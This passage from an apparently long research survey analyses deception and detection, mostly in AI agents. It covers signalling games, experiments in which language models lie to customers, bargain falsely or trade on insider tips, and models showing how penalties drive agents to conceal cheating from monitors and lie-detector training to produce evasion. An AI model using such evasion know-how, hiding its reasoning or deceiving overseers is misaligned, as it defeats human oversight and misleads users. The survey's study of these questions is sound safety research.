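| 0.19 to 0.67 | Mixes true and false appearances | Believes appearances unless there is an alarm, and usually reverses them if there is |
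| 0.67 to 0.83 | Makes all systems look inactive | Never attacks |
| Above 0.83 | Makes all systems look active, or all inactive | Never attacks |

The detector influences the attacker only when the share of honeypots is in a middle range. Outside that range, one kind of system is so common that even an alarm should not change the attacker's decision. When 28% of the systems are honeypots, the defender fakes activity on about 53% of the honeypots and hides activity on about 9% of the production systems. The attacker reverses its guess after 83% of alarms.

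In the middle range, the receiver's equilibrium strategy gives it the same expected payoff whatever the sender does. With the detector above, the receiver guesses correctly with probability β/(α + β), or 75%, whether the message is true or false. This is useful to a counterpart that cannot predict the deceiver's strategy, because the formula requires only the detector's error rates.

A detector can miss fewer false messages by flagging more true ones, or the reverse. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if its true positive rate is higher than the share of true messages it leaves unflagged, and conservative if that rate is lower. The table compares detectors with the same gap of 0.6 between their true and false positive rates. It assumes the middle range, and its figures for the share of true messages also assume that correct guesses about both states are equally valuable.

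| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | True messages | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.70 | 0.10 | 25% | 75% |
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.20 | jumps from 20% to 80% | 80% |
| Aggressive | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% | 75% |

Aggressive detectors lead to mostly true messages and conservative detectors to mostly false ones, but the receiver guesses equally well with either. A receiver who knows that most messages are false can still learn from them. The share of honest messages is therefore a poor measure of how well the receiver is protected. A designer who wants the receiver to make good decisions should choose the balanced detector, while one who values honesty for its own sake may prefer an aggressive one.

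### When a deceiver benefits from a better detector

The defender sometimes does better if the attacker has a more accurate detector. Suppose 10% of the systems are honeypots. With a poor detector, the attacker ignores alarms and attacks everything, including every production system. If the detector had a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the middle range, where the attacker pays attention to alarms, would start at about 7% honeypots instead of 19%. The attacker would then attack less often.

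The defender gains because an attack on a production system does great damage, while the defender loses little when an attacker withdraws from a honeypot. When 40% of systems are honeypots, the attacker is already cautious, and Pawlick and colleagues find that the defender does best against the least accurate of the three detectors they compare. Leaving visible signs of deception can therefore deter the other side, but only if it would otherwise act recklessly and the deceiver has much to lose from that.

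Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, also describe a receiver who can investigate. The hidden state is a number on a scale, and the sender wants the receiver to overestimate it. In this version, exaggeration carries a penalty for the sender. Up to a certain point, each true value leads to a different exaggerated report, so the receiver can infer the true value. Closer to the top, the sender runs out of room to exaggerate and gives the same report for many values. The receiver then divides that range into two parts and investigates which one contains the true value. Below that range, even large exaggerations need no investigation, because the receiver can correct for them.

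### Choosing between a fixed schedule and a strategic checker

A larger penalty can reduce undetected false claims when buyers check at a fixed rate, but increase them when buyers choose how often to check. Suppose the penalty in the market example doubles to 16 dollars while buyers are programmed to challenge a quarter of all claims. A false claim then earns the seller 2 dollars on average and an honest sale earns 4, so a profit-maximising seller stops misreporting. If buyers instead choose how often to challenge, and the platform keeps the extra money, 12.5% of claims are still false and more of them go undetected. A penalty that works with programmed buyers therefore may not work with buyers that can learn.

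Fixing the audit rate removes this feedback, but how the designer splits the penalty between probability and severity still matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained language models under random audits, keeping the product of audit probability and penalty at 1. The rate at which a judge preferred the trained model's answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability. A 2% chance of a penalty of 50 gave a rate of 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits. This fits the earlier calculations, in which learners needed far more experience to discover rare penalties.

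The audit rate can change even without a strategic inspector if the audit rule responds to the model's answers. In the same study, audits targeted answers on which two automatic scores disagreed, and were meant to cover 5% of answers. The disagreement grew as training changed the model, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. The model did not learn to avoid these audits on a large scale.

Agarwal and colleagues instead trained both sides and adjusted their rewards during training. One language model wrote a program or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that would expose a bug. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the pair, favouring those that had produced better results. Adjusting the rewards might keep the first model reliable without constant auditing. In their basic theoretical model, no fixed set of rewards can sustain that outcome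 as an equilibrium.

The share of tasks on which the first model submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29% with the controller and stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate was 57% with the controller and 84% with a simple fixed reward for correctness, but with the controller the model declined so often that it solved fewer tasks overall. The evidence is preliminary because Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once. The experiment shows a way to keep a checker active, but it does not directly test whether the checker deters deception, because wrong code is not necessarily deceptive.

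## Language-model agents and the believed chance of being caught

Language-model agents often enter a game without any training in it. They act on a believed detection probability, which may be far from the true one. They take this belief from the prompt, infer it from the other side's behaviour or guess.

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio under pressure to perform. The model received an insider tip, traded on it and hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. When the experimenters raised the perceived risk of being caught, GPT-4 traded on the tip less often. It still did so some of the time when the risk was high and the possible profit low, whereas a profit-maximiser would have stopped completely at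 some point.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot correct

Xu and colleagues model an agent that knows its payoffs but not the detection probability, and that considers only probabilities within a fixed interval. If the interval runs from 0 to 0.10, the agent can believe that the counterpart notices 5% of deceptions, but not 50%.

After each deception, the agent sees whether the counterpart noticed. Over many deceptions, it settles on the probability in its interval that best fits the record, the one closest to the share of deceptions that were detected. Honesty earns the same reward whatever the detection probability is, so every belief in the interval fits a fully honest record equally well.

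The table applies this to the standard payoffs, with a break-even probability of 0.45 and a true detection probability of 0.70. At that true probability, deception has an average payoff of −40, compared with 10 for honesty.

| Agent | Possible beliefs | Belief after many deceptions | What deception then seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 80 |
| Conflicted | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.60 | −20 |
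| Pessimistic | 0.90 to 1 | 0.90 | −80 |

The overconfident agent always deceives because its estimate of the chance of being caught can never reach the break-even point. Even a long series of detections raises that estimate only to 0.10, where deception still looks eight times as good as honesty. The pessimistic agent never deceives, even if the true risk is zero, because its estimate can never fall to the break-even point.

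The conflicted agent's interval includes beliefs on both sides of break-even. If it deceives for long enough, it learns that the risk is high and stops. If it starts with a high estimate, it stays honest without testing that estimate. But an honest record is also consistent with a belief of 0.20, at which deception seems to be worth 60. Xu and colleagues therefore call this agent's honesty brittle. If the true risk were below 0.45, the conflicted agent could come to deceive permanently, because its experience would confirm that deception is worthwhile.

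The brittleness depends on the agent forgetting. An agent that kept its whole record would learn more about the risk each time it returned to deception, and honest rounds would not erase what it had learned. At a true risk of 0.70, its estimate would eventually stay above break-even and it would stop deceiving. The theory gives the set of behaviours that cannot be ruled out in the long run, but the agent may not keep returning to all of them.

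Xu and colleagues conclude that whether the agent deceives depends on the beliefs it can hold, not on the size of the penalty or the true risk. Their model supports this for the true risk, as long as that risk stays above the break-even probability, but not for the penalty. A harsher penalty lowers the break-even probability, and the agent knows its payoffs. If detection paid −1,000 instead of −100, the break-even probability would fall from 0.45 to 0.08. The overconfident agent could then learn to believe the risk is 0.10, which is above break-even, and would stop deceiving. Any detection payoff below −800 has this effect.

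### The experiment with prompted beliefs

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues had language models choose repeatedly between REPORT, the honest action, and EXPLOIT, an attempt to get past a security system, with the standard payoffs. The true detection probability ranged from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the prompt at each step showed the actions and results of the previous ten.

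The experiment used six models from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B from Alibaba, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. Each model played ten runs for every combination of prompt and detection probability. The deception rate is the share of EXPLOIT choices in the last 20 steps.

| Prompt | Role | Instruction about the risk | Deception rate |
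|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | "Red Team hacker" | Below 10%, rarely updated even after failures | Near 100% at every true risk |
| Conflicted | Uncertain decision-maker | Observed share of failures, kept between 10% and 60% | Intermediate, falling as the true risk rises |
| Pessimistic | Cautious security researcher | Above 90% | Near zero at every true risk |

With the overconfident prompt and a detection probability of 1, the models still chose EXPLOIT almost every time, even though the prompt showed ten attempts that had all failed, each losing 100. The pessimistic prompt kept the models honest even when the system never caught anyone.

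These results are weak evidence about beliefs because the prompts changed much more than beliefs. A model that keeps attacking after being instructed to "rarely update this belief, even after failures" may just be following instructions. The prompts also assign different roles. A red-team hacker's job is to attack systems, while the pessimistic prompt makes safety the model's highest priority, which changes its goal as well as its estimate of the risk. A cleaner test would give every model the same role and goal and change only the stated probability.

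The experiment also kept the payoffs fixed, so it cannot show that penalties are unimportant. The models did deceive less as detection became more likely when given the conflicted prompt, the only one that told them to estimate the risk from results.

Xu and colleagues interpret the intermediate rates under that prompt as the brittleness their theory predicts, but small samples could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the true risk is 0.30, low enough that exploiting is the better choice, and the visible record contains three attempts. There is a 22% chance that at least two of them failed, which would put the estimate at its upper limit of 0.60 and make honesty look better. The record is also short enough that a failed attempt drops out of it after ten further steps. A model that treats the lack of recorded failures as a sign of low risk would then try again, so it would exploit about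 once every 11 steps even if detection were certain.

The same six models were more responsive in a companion experiment on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model could agree or correct the user. The prompt's instructions were to maximise a satisfaction score and check the model's history for what had earned points. The models almost always corrected the user when corrections usually earned a point and agreement usually did not, and almost always agreed when the rewards were reversed.

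The models did not always find the better action. When agreeing and correcting both usually earned a point, the models often kept agreeing, even in cases where correcting would have earned at least as many points, because an agent that keeps receiving points for agreeing has little incentive to try anything else.

Together, the experiments show that a prompt can make a model ignore repeated penalties, which matters when someone other than the game's designer writes the prompt. They do not show that models ignore penalties when the prompt leaves them free to learn.

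Xu and colleagues propose building agents that cannot assign a low probability to detection. For example, a separate module could estimate the risk and never report less than a fixed minimum. They also suggest training on more examples of failure and caution, or editing the parts of a network that represent the risk. They tested none of these methods. Prompts are a poor substitute because another prompt can override them.

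The minimum needed also depends on the payoffs. A minimum of 0.50 is enough when break-even is 0.45, but not when detection leaves the deceiver with zero, which raises break-even to 0.90. An agent that always overestimates its risk of detection may also struggle with tasks that need accurate estimates, such as helping an auditor decide where to look.

Agents facing the same check can also differ in how likely they think it is. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, found that a model of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI fitted the records better when its agents held different beliefs about whether a grader would check how they got their answers.

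### When the prompt states the penalty

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tests a stated penalty more directly. In its bargaining task, two copies of the same model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. Each copy knows only its own true value. After three rounds of discussion, each commits to a claimed value, and the experimenters count the claim as a lie if it overstates the true value by more than 10%.

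The prompt states an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for a false valuation. A penalty of 80 cancels the gain from lying when the two true values are furthest apart, and a penalty of 250 always exceeds the gain. In one game without a penalty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had no mechanical incentive to report truthfully, then claimed a value of 80 when its true value was 1.

At a penalty of 250, lying fell to nearly zero in five models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). All five are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The sixth, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, is not a reasoning model, and the penalty barely affected it. Llama lied in fewer than 10% of cases overall, the lowest rate of the six. Zaman and colleagues suggest that it was not weighing the expected loss, but it was the only non-reasoning model tested,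 so the cause could be something else about Llama. The paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for the models it calls GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so those two results may come from older versions.

This is fairly good evidence that reasoning models respond to a penalty when the prompt includes it in the payoffs. It agrees with the purchasing experiment of Okamoto and colleagues, where a likely fine restored Gemini 3 Flash's compliance. But the bargaining prompt states the expected penalty, which already combines probability and severity, so the models did not have to estimate how likely detection was. The results therefore cannot show whether the models would treat a small chance of a large fine the same as a large chance of a small one.

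Vaguer incentives had much less effect. In four other tasks, the prompt described only how the model's performance would be measured, for example by the size of its token balance. The average response to these incentives was between 0.01 and 0.08 on the scale of each task's manipulation score, compared with 0.25 for the bargaining penalty. All these incentives reached the models only as text. The bargaining penalty may have worked better because the prompt tied a number to a particular action, which let the models calculate whether lying was worthwhile.

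### When the model has to infer the risk

KnownLieBench, the customer-service benchmark from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, varied how likely customers were to check a claim by changing their initial trust. In a typical case, a customer is entitled to a refund on their card, and the agent might invent a rule about opened packages so that the company keeps the money.

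The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas, including airline refunds, security deposits and debt collection. The study measures lying in the 64 cases where the customer is right. It tested each of the 18 models on every case under three kinds of instruction: an honest control, a business incentive that did not mention lying, and an explicit order to deny the claim and give a false reason.

With the incentive alone, the 18 models lied in 24–25% of cases on average at every level of initial trust. The order to lie raised the average to about 69%, again regardless of trust. In the honest control, no model with a reported rate lied in more than 2.1% of cases.

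The table shows five models under the business incentive. The rates of detection are shares of the lies that each model told.

| Model | Lies, low trust | Lies, high trust | Detected, low trust | Detected, high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 54% | 79% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 47% | 84% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 39% | 61% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 22% | 65% | 14% |
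| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | none to detect | none to detect |

Gemini 3.5 Flash lied about as often when customers caught 61% of its lies as when they caught 16%. Llama 3.3 70B even lied less when its lies were less likely to be caught, although each rate is based on at most 64 cases and may partly reflect chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, like GPT-5.5, almost never lied, so their honesty cannot have depended much on the customer's trust either.

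Lying also succeeded more often when customers were more trusting. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies to suspicious customers escaped detection and achieved the company's aim, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones. An agent that knew this and cared about the company's aim would have had a much stronger reason to lie to trusting customers.

The most likely explanation is that the models could not tell in time how likely a lie was to be detected. A customer shows suspicion mainly by challenging a claim, and by then the agent may already have lied. Detected lies also carried no fine. The results are therefore good evidence that actual detectability did not affect these agents' choices in this setting, but only weak evidence about what they would do if the prompt told them that the customer checks four out of five claims.

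The customer was a language model, GPT-4o mini, following written instructions about trust. Real customers may show their suspicion earlier or in other ways, which would give an agent more information.

### When everyone sees the lie afterwards

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the players learn about every broken announcement at the end of the round. Five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, publicly announces what it will do, and then chooses its action. Afterwards, all agents see the announcements, actions and payoffs, and rate how much they trust each other from 1 to 5. Their ratings and comments appear in the next round's prompt.

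Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, first in groups of five copies of the same model. The table gives some of the rates at which agents broke their announcements.

| Model | Game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Diner's Dilemma: the group splits the bill equally | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
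| GPT-5.2 | Public Goods: the group shares a common pool | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth round |
| Llama 4 Maverick | El Farol Bar: going out is fun only if few others go | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 72% | 10% in the last round |
| GPT-5.2 | Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must pay or all lose | 10% | 33–38% from the fifth round |

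When exposure was certain, some groups became honest, others never changed, and one broke its word increasingly often. In most games with high rates of broken promises, the agents had already described breaking them in their private plans. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements followed such a plan, so it mostly changed its choice after the other agents' announcements.

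Exposure may deter so little because it barely affects payoffs in some of these games. In the Diner's Dilemma, the reported payoffs imply that an expensive meal is worth 5 more to the person who orders it and adds 6 to the bill. Since five people split the bill, the person ordering pays only 1.2 of that and gains 3.8, whatever the others do. The others can punish a liar only by ordering expensive meals themselves, which is already in their interest. GPT-5.2's agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and rated each other's trustworthiness at about 1. They earned 2 per round, the same as they would have earned by announcing their orders truthfully.

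Agents that became honest did not always cooperate, either. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, nearly all of them at first announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced expensive meals. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4, but they kept ordering the same meals and their payoff stayed at 2.

Another possible explanation for Claude's sudden change after the first round is that it had expected its choice to remain secret. The prompt for the final choice calls that choice private, and agents first see each other's actions in the report at the end of the round. Claude may have learned only then that everyone could compare its choice with its announcement. GPT-5.2 received the same information in the Diner's Dilemma but did not change its behavior. To separate a change in believed risk from a change in strategy, an experiment would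 have to tell some groups in advance that their choices will become public.

An agent may also break its announcement without benefiting. Five Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which earned each of them about 3 per round. They misled each other in 98% of cases and did better than GPT-5.2. Many of these cases would not count as deception if deception means causing a false belief for one's own benefit.

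In mixed groups, an agent could earn less by honouring other agents' announcements. A single Llama agent with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced cheap meals, but they then ordered expensive ones. Exposing broken promises protects an agent only if it acts on what it sees, and here the gap lasted for all ten rounds although Llama saw the others' broken promises after each one.

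Remembering other players may not change how often agents make false statements either. In a sustainability game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone. Their announcements were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. Giving the agents a memory of their neighbours left the overall rates largely unchanged. These figures also include bluffs, where an agent threatens an attack but doesn't carry it out.

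### When players have to pay to inspect each other

The village game of Zaman and colleagues adds a fee for checking and a penalty. Six agents each receive 20 tokens a round for eight rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 and shares it equally. Players can pledge an amount, pay 2 tokens to inspect another player, accuse someone publicly and vote for a penalty of 5 tokens.

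That penalty is too small to stop serious cheating. At a multiplier of 1.8, a player who keeps one token loses only 0.30 from its own share of the pool, so keeping all 20 yields a net gain of 14. If the player loses only 5 tokens a round when caught, this would be profitable even if detection were certain. The inspector also pays the full cost of a check that benefits the whole group.

In a sample game, Claude Opus 4.7 was prompted to enrich itself through deception. In the first round, it pledged 15 tokens and contributed 10. One player inspected it that round, while two others inspected a player that had contributed all 12 tokens it pledged. Over the whole game, Claude contributed an average of 7.5 fewer tokens per round than it promised. Despite the inspections, no player's free-riding led to a public accusation.

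In this game, the wording of the prompt had the largest effect on how many tokens the tested model kept, about three times that of the stated incentives. Grok 4 kept none of its tokens when the prompt forbade manipulation and 96% of them when the prompt allowed it. Zaman and colleagues did not vary the price of inspection or the penalty, so their results cannot show how the models respond to detectability. Their main measure, the share of tokens a player keeps, captures selfishness whether or not the player lied about it.

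Agents may also respond to suspicion by changing how they deceive. In the game *Among Us*, hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out by the other players. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models playing the game used more deceptive language in games with more ejections. Agents that lied outright or stayed silent tended to lose, while vague statements had little relation to the result. These are only correlations, and agents already in trouble may lie more, but they suggest that vagueness carried less risk than a claim others could prove false.

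## When penalties on detected deception produce concealment

An agent can avoid a penalty for detected deception by being honest or by deceiving in ways that the counterpart is less likely to notice, so the penalty rewards both. In Byrd's simulated market, for example, the spoofing detector gave the guided trader low scores, but other traders still lost heavily to that trader.

Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, describes the same problem in law enforcement. A longer sentence for securities fraud deters some fraud, but it also leads those who still commit it to put more effort into hiding it. Becker's model gives an offender a single probability of detection, whereas in Sanchirico's account the offender can lower that probability by putting more effort into avoiding detection.

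### A model of overt and concealed cheating

*Fixed or just hidden?*, a November 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg, applies this idea to an AI agent in training. The agent receives a series of tasks, some of which have no honest solution. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a task. Honest work on a solvable task reduces this by e, leaving a net reward of 1 − e. On an unsolvable task, an honest agent gives up and gets 0.

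The agent can also cheat by collecting the reward without doing the task, which amounts to a false claim of success. Cheating subtracts k from the agent's net reward, and concealing it subtracts a further c. A monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d_K.

At first, detection has no consequences. Overt cheating pays 1 − k and concealed cheating pays 1 − k − c, so the agent has no reason to hide anything. Then the developer starts to withhold the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. The expected payoffs become

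1 − d_O − k for overt cheating, and

1 − d_K − c − k for concealed cheating.

Subtracting the first from the second gives d_O − d_K − c. Concealed cheating therefore pays more than overt cheating when

d_O − d_K > c.

The left side is the expected loss that concealment avoids, and the right side is what concealment costs. If this condition holds, the penalty removes cheating from unsolvable tasks only when concealed cheating pays less than giving up. Setting 1 − d_K − c − k below 0 gives

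d_K > 1 − c − k.

In the paper's example, e is 0.05, k is 0.01 and c is 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating.

| Action | Payoff without a penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Overt cheating is the best action on every task until the penalty is added, which makes honest work best on solvable tasks and concealed cheating best on unsolvable ones. To remove cheating from the unsolvable tasks, the monitor would have to detect more than 97% of concealed cheating. If the developer combined monitors that each detected 10% of concealed cheating independently of the others, it would need 34 of them. No number would be enough if they all missed the same 5% of cases.

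The agent may be uncertain which tasks it can solve. If it assigns probability w to a task being unsolvable, honest work yields (1 − w) × 0.95 on average, while concealed cheating still yields 0.87. The agent therefore works honestly only if w is below about 0.08. In one of Hochberg's simulations, an agent with a rough indication of which tasks it could solve cheated and hid it on 43% of the solvable ones.

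A light penalty can be worse than none for a developer who wants to see what the agent is doing. Suppose the developer withholds the reward in only one in ten detected cases. Overt cheating then yields 0.90, honest work 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.96, so the agent cheats and conceals it on every task.

### Why a penalty can seem to work at first

In the model, a behaviour becomes more common when it earns more reward than the agent's current average. Concealed cheating is rare when the penalty begins, because overt cheating earned more reward until then. In the example, where 30% of tasks are unsolvable, the share of episodes that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%. The agent ends up cheating on all of the unsolvable tasks, but the monitor detects only a tenth of the cheating.

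How long concealed cheating takes to overtake overt cheating depends on the learning method. In the basic model, making concealed cheating ten times rarer at the start less than doubles that time. Initial rarity mattered far more in simulations with a small neural network, where concealed cheating typically took over after 250 updates if it began at 1% of actions and after 18,450 if it began at 0.1%. In 7 of 20 runs at the lower frequency, it had not taken over after 20,000 updates. A penalty may therefore work throughout a short training run.

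An experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Hochberg cites, fits this pattern. They penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model, which read its reasoning, caught it cheating. After limited training, the first model was more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. In an Anthropic experiment where the cheating was blatant and easy to detect, penalising it prevented both the cheating and its spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The theoretical model predicts concealment, as in the first experiment, when d_K is low, and prevention, as in the second, when detection is nearly certain, although neither experiment measured d_K.

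Unsolvable tasks are common enough to matter here. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents were working on a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their shared message board. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would audit their records, and they disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records investigators examined. This shows that agents may try to hide their actions when they expect a check, but not that earlier penalties had taught them to.

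### Why a larger fine widens the gap

Suppose that detected cheating also incurs a fine F, measured in units of the reward. Overt cheating then loses a further d_O × F on average and concealed cheating loses d_K × F. The condition for concealment to pay more than overt cheating becomes

(1 + F) × (d_O − d_K) > c.

Raising the fine makes this easier to satisfy, because the agent pays it nine times as often for overt cheating as for concealed cheating.

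| Fine | Overt cheating | Concealed cheating | Advantage of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 1 | −0.81 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| 5 | −4.41 | 0.37 | 4.78 |
| 8.7 | −7.74 | 0 | 7.74 |
| 10 | −8.91 | −0.13 | 8.78 |

A fine of five times the reward makes overt cheating much worse than giving up, but concealed cheating is still better than giving up. To remove the incentive to cheat on unsolvable tasks, the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward (0.87/0.10). If the monitor also flags 5% of honest episodes, the fine must exceed 17.4 times the reward, and honest work on a solvable task then earns 0.03 instead of 0.95. No fine is large enough if the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest behaviour.

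The developer also cannot work out how large the penalty must be from how often the monitor flags episodes. If the monitor flags 3% of episodes, the agent might be cheating overtly in about 3% of all episodes or covertly in 30%.

Larger fines still deter to some extent. Each additional unit of fine lowers the payoff of concealed cheating by 0.10, so a large enough fine makes it no longer worthwhile. Sanchirico similarly argues that the time and money offenders spend on hiding also deter them, because they make the offence less attractive. A small increase in the sanction deters a perfectly rational offender as much as it would if the offender could not respond by hiding better.

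Sanchirico argues that punishing cover-ups discourages them, but also gives offenders who still hide their offences a reason to hide the cover-up more carefully. A heavier fine may even lead offenders to commit worse offences, if severity can vary. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) study offenders who choose both how serious a crime to commit and how much to spend on avoiding detection. A higher fine leads them to spend more on avoidance, and the lower risk of detection can then make a more serious crime profitable. The outcome depends on whether the fine rises at every level of severity or more steeply for more serious crimes.

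### Training a language model against a lie detector

Hochberg's model assumes that the agent has a concealed option and knows that option's payoff. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether language models find such an option during training. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

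The experiment had four steps.

1. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, which reads a language model's internal activity as it processes an answer.
2. Simulated reviewers compared the truthful and deceptive answers in the other training examples. An undetected lie was worth 2 to them, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.
3. A language model, usually Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, learned from the reviewers' preferences.
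4. GPT-4o judged how many of the trained model's answers were deceptive. It agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

The reward for an undetected lie represents the preferences of hurried reviewers who choose a pleasing falsehood if nothing alerts them to it. The detector influenced only the reviewers' preferences, so the language model never received the detector's scores.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the scores a reward model gives them. The reward model is a second network that has learned to predict what reviewers prefer. With DPO, the model learns directly from fixed pairs of answers and never tries its own. GRPO therefore allows much more exploration. The table shows three of the trained models and the model they started from.

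| Training | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped above 85% once the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies, and the detector used in training missed almost all of these lies. With DPO, the deception rate increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

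The results also depended on regularization, which penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model, in this experiment a mostly honest one. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, GRPO with weak regularization produced undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while strong regularization brought deception close to zero. When the detector caught about 90%, the strength of regularization mattered much less.

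These results are good evidence that the same penalty can produce either honesty or concealment, depending on how training is set up. The exact thresholds are less certain, because Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Such detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

### Why the average detection rate misleads

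If the detector caught every lie with the same probability p, the break-even value of p would be (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or one third. A detection rate of 57% is well above this and makes the average lie worth only 0.29. Yet the model trained with GRPO against a detector with that rate lied in 93% of its answers.

The figure of 57% is an average over the lies in the dataset, and the model can tell lies that are caught less often. Suppose the detector catches 95% of one kind of lie and none of another, and the first kind makes up 60% of the dataset. The average is still 57%, but a lie of the first kind is worth −0.85 and a lie of the second kind is worth 2, twice as much as the truth. A model that learns to tell only the second kind faces no risk of detection. The break-even rule still holds, but p has to be the detection probability of the safest lie the model can find.

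Accurate detectors produced honest models, even though a detector that catches 95% of lies still misses some. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the missed lies were too few for the reward model to learn what they had in common. When the detector caught around 60% of lies, a version of the reward model recognised about 70% of the undetected ones, compared with about 35% when the detector caught 88%. They doubt that this explains the whole effect, because deception rose much more sharply than recognition did as detection fell. At the same detection rate, a reward model that learned more efficiently generally led to more deception. These models may therefore have been honest partly because of limits on what they could learn.

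### Random and predictable checks

Random checks leave the agent no safe kind of lie to discover. In Cundy and Gleave's main setup, half of 120,000 answers are lies, and expensive reviewers check every answer the detector flags. With a detector that catches 80% of lies, this takes about 54,600 reviews, including those needed to train the detector. If the reviewers instead checked that many answers at random and always recognised a lie, every lie would have about a 0.46 chance of being caught. That is above one third, so no kind of lie would be profitable.

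When lies are rare, random checks become too infrequent to deter them. If only a tenth of answers are lies and the designer uses a cheaper detector, 18,000 reviews are enough to examine everything it flags. The detector catches 80% of lies, so the average lie is worth −0.4 to the agent. The same number of random reviews would cover 15% of answers, and a lie would be worth roughly 1.5. A designer with a small budget therefore has to choose between random checks that don't deter lying and a detector whose blind spots the agent may learn.

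Varying the detection method can help with this choice. Suppose one detector catches 90% of one kind of lie and 10% of another, and a second detector has the opposite strengths. If the designer always uses the first detector, the safest lie carries a risk of 0.10 and is worth 1.7. If the designer picks a detector at random for each answer, both kinds carry a risk of 0.50 and are worth 0.5. The average detection rate is the same in both cases if the two kinds of lie are equally common. Okat (2016), in *Deterring fraud by looking away*, argues for randomising audit methods because people who face the same method many times can learn its weaknesses. In the extreme case, an auditor does better by refusing to audit, even if audits are free, because the fraudster learns something from each audit.

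*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) found such learning in a randomised trial among vendors of illegal fish in Chile. Mystery shoppers tracked the vendors every day while the government ran audits. Audits were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule or were very frequent, because vendors learned to exploit the loopholes. When detection is frequent, a learner therefore needs fewer deceptions to discover that it can be caught, as the earlier calculations showed, but it also learns sooner which deceptions escape.

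### Evidence that heavier penalties reduced misbehaviour

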